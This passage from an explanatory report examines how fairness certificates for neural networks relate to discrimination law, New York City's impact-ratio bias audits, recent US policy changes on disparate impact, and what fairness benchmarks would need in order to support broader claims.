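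Selbst and colleagues also warn against moving a fairness standard from one use to another. An employer who interviews a weak candidate loses a little time, but a court that wrongly rates someone as dangerous may keep an innocent person in jail. The population and the errors that matter most depend on the use, but a dependency fairness query could be the same for an employer and a court. The proof can still help an investigation. If a court's decisions differ by race and a proof covers the software at the cut-offs in use, investigators can rule out that the software uses race directly and concentrate on proxies, labels and judges.

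### What law and audits ask

Discrimination law commonly distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected attribute and applying a neutral rule that harms one group more. A fairness certificate is relevant mainly to the first, which European law calls direct discrimination and US law usually calls disparate treatment. The second is indirect discrimination in European law and usually disparate impact in US law, and the National Law Review explains that it needs no apparent intent to discriminate.

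Even there, the match is imperfect. A lender that chose postcodes to exclude Black applicants would be discriminating deliberately, but its network would pass. A network may also fail even though its use is legal. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* notes that US constitutional law usually forbids using sex as a proxy for other traits but permits some distinctions, such as different training requirements for men and women at a military college.

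New York City requires bias audits that measure the outcomes of automated hiring tools. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use such a tool only if it has been audited within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. Law Firm Alliance's *Updates on NYC AI Employment Decision Tools* (2022) explains that, under the draft rule, the auditor then divides each rate by that of the most selected category. The result, called the impact ratio, is the same kind of ratio as in a group fairness query.

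The table applies the ratio to examples from this and earlier sections. The Berkeley row assumes that sex did not affect admission among applicants to the same department with the same qualifications.

| Example | Dependency fairness | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lender that decides by postcode | holds | 0.375 |
| Berkeley admissions | holds | 0.795 |
| Hiring network, all profiles equally common | violated | 0.786 |
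| Hiring network, low scores rare | violated | 0.949 |

The two tests can therefore disagree in both directions. The postcode lender could raise its ratio without using race, but only by relying less on postcodes. If it approves a share $p_N$ of applicants from the north and $p_S$ from the south, regardless of race, the gap between white and Black approval rates is

$$(0.8p_N + 0.2p_S) - (0.3p_N + 0.7p_S) = 0.5(p_N - p_S)$$

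To reach a ratio of 0.8 while approving everyone in the north, it would have to approve about 63 per cent of applicants in the south.

An impact ratio also doesn't show why outcomes differ between groups. One comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based only on impact ratios equates bias with differences between groups. Selbst and colleagues explain that the four-fifths threshold is only the first step of the US legal test for disparate impact. The employer can then show that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can respond with an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Neither a ratio nor a certificate can establish whether the method meets that standard or whether such an alternative exists.

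US federal agencies have recently withdrawn much of their support for disparate impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reports that an April 2025 executive order directed the government to stop enforcing this form of liability, and that in summer 2026 the Department of Labor removed it from its rules for federally funded programmes. Weeks earlier, the Justice Department had called the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* describes a November 2025 proposal to remove disparate impact from the federal credit rules.

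US federal policy now puts more emphasis on intentional discrimination, which makes evidence about direct use of an attribute more relevant. But private plaintiffs and state and local governments can still bring disparate impact claims against employers, according to former officials quoted by HR Dive, and New York City's audits rest on city law. US employers would therefore be unwise to treat a fairness certificate as a complete defence. The same applies in the EU, where equality law covers indirect as well as direct discrimination.

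### What a benchmark would need to support wider claims

The existing fairness benchmarks are adequate for comparing verifiers. Wider claims would require more information than a network file and a query.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The software never uses sex directly | the deployed network, its encoding and the cut-offs in use |
| Men and women have similar chances | a current sample of applicants with their sex recorded |
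| A few biased labels did not decide the result | the training data, training program and random seeds |
| The organisation's decisions are fair | records of what staff did with the output, and a justification for the factors used |

Deployed models with documentation would be the most valuable addition to the benchmarks and probably the hardest to obtain. Lenders and employers have commercial reasons to keep their networks private, and publishing a network could help applicants manipulate it. An auditor with confidential access could instead run the verifier and publish the query, the result and the version of the network. In New York City, an auditor who already calculates selection rates for a hiring tool could do this during the same audit, if the tool is a network that current verifiers can handle.

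Benchmark data should be recent and come from people who faced the decision in question, which rules out even the newer census tasks. A benchmark should also state which population its sample represents, including the place, the dates and how people entered the sample. For a lender, the sample would ideally include applicants who were refused. Nobody knows whether they would have repaid, so the benchmark could report how often the network approves them but not how often it is wrong about them.

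Group measures should appear next to every proof. Tumlin and colleagues found that when a developer tries to make a network fairer, one of these results can improve while the other gets worse, so publishing only one could hide the decline. Besides impact ratios, a benchmark could include error rates for each group and the number of people behind each figure. Many organisations don't have the data for this. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that group measures can't be applied directly when demographic information is incomplete, so a benchmark's developers would have to explain how they filled the gaps.

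Benchmark makers could add some of this without access to deployed software. Each network could come with queries for several cut-offs and one that treats a likely proxy as a protected attribute. They could also include artificial networks such as the postcode lender's, for which the correct answers are UNSAT for race, SAT for postcode and an impact ratio of 0.375. Verifiers would solve these quickly, but anyone who published only the race result would omit the postcode result and the impact ratio.
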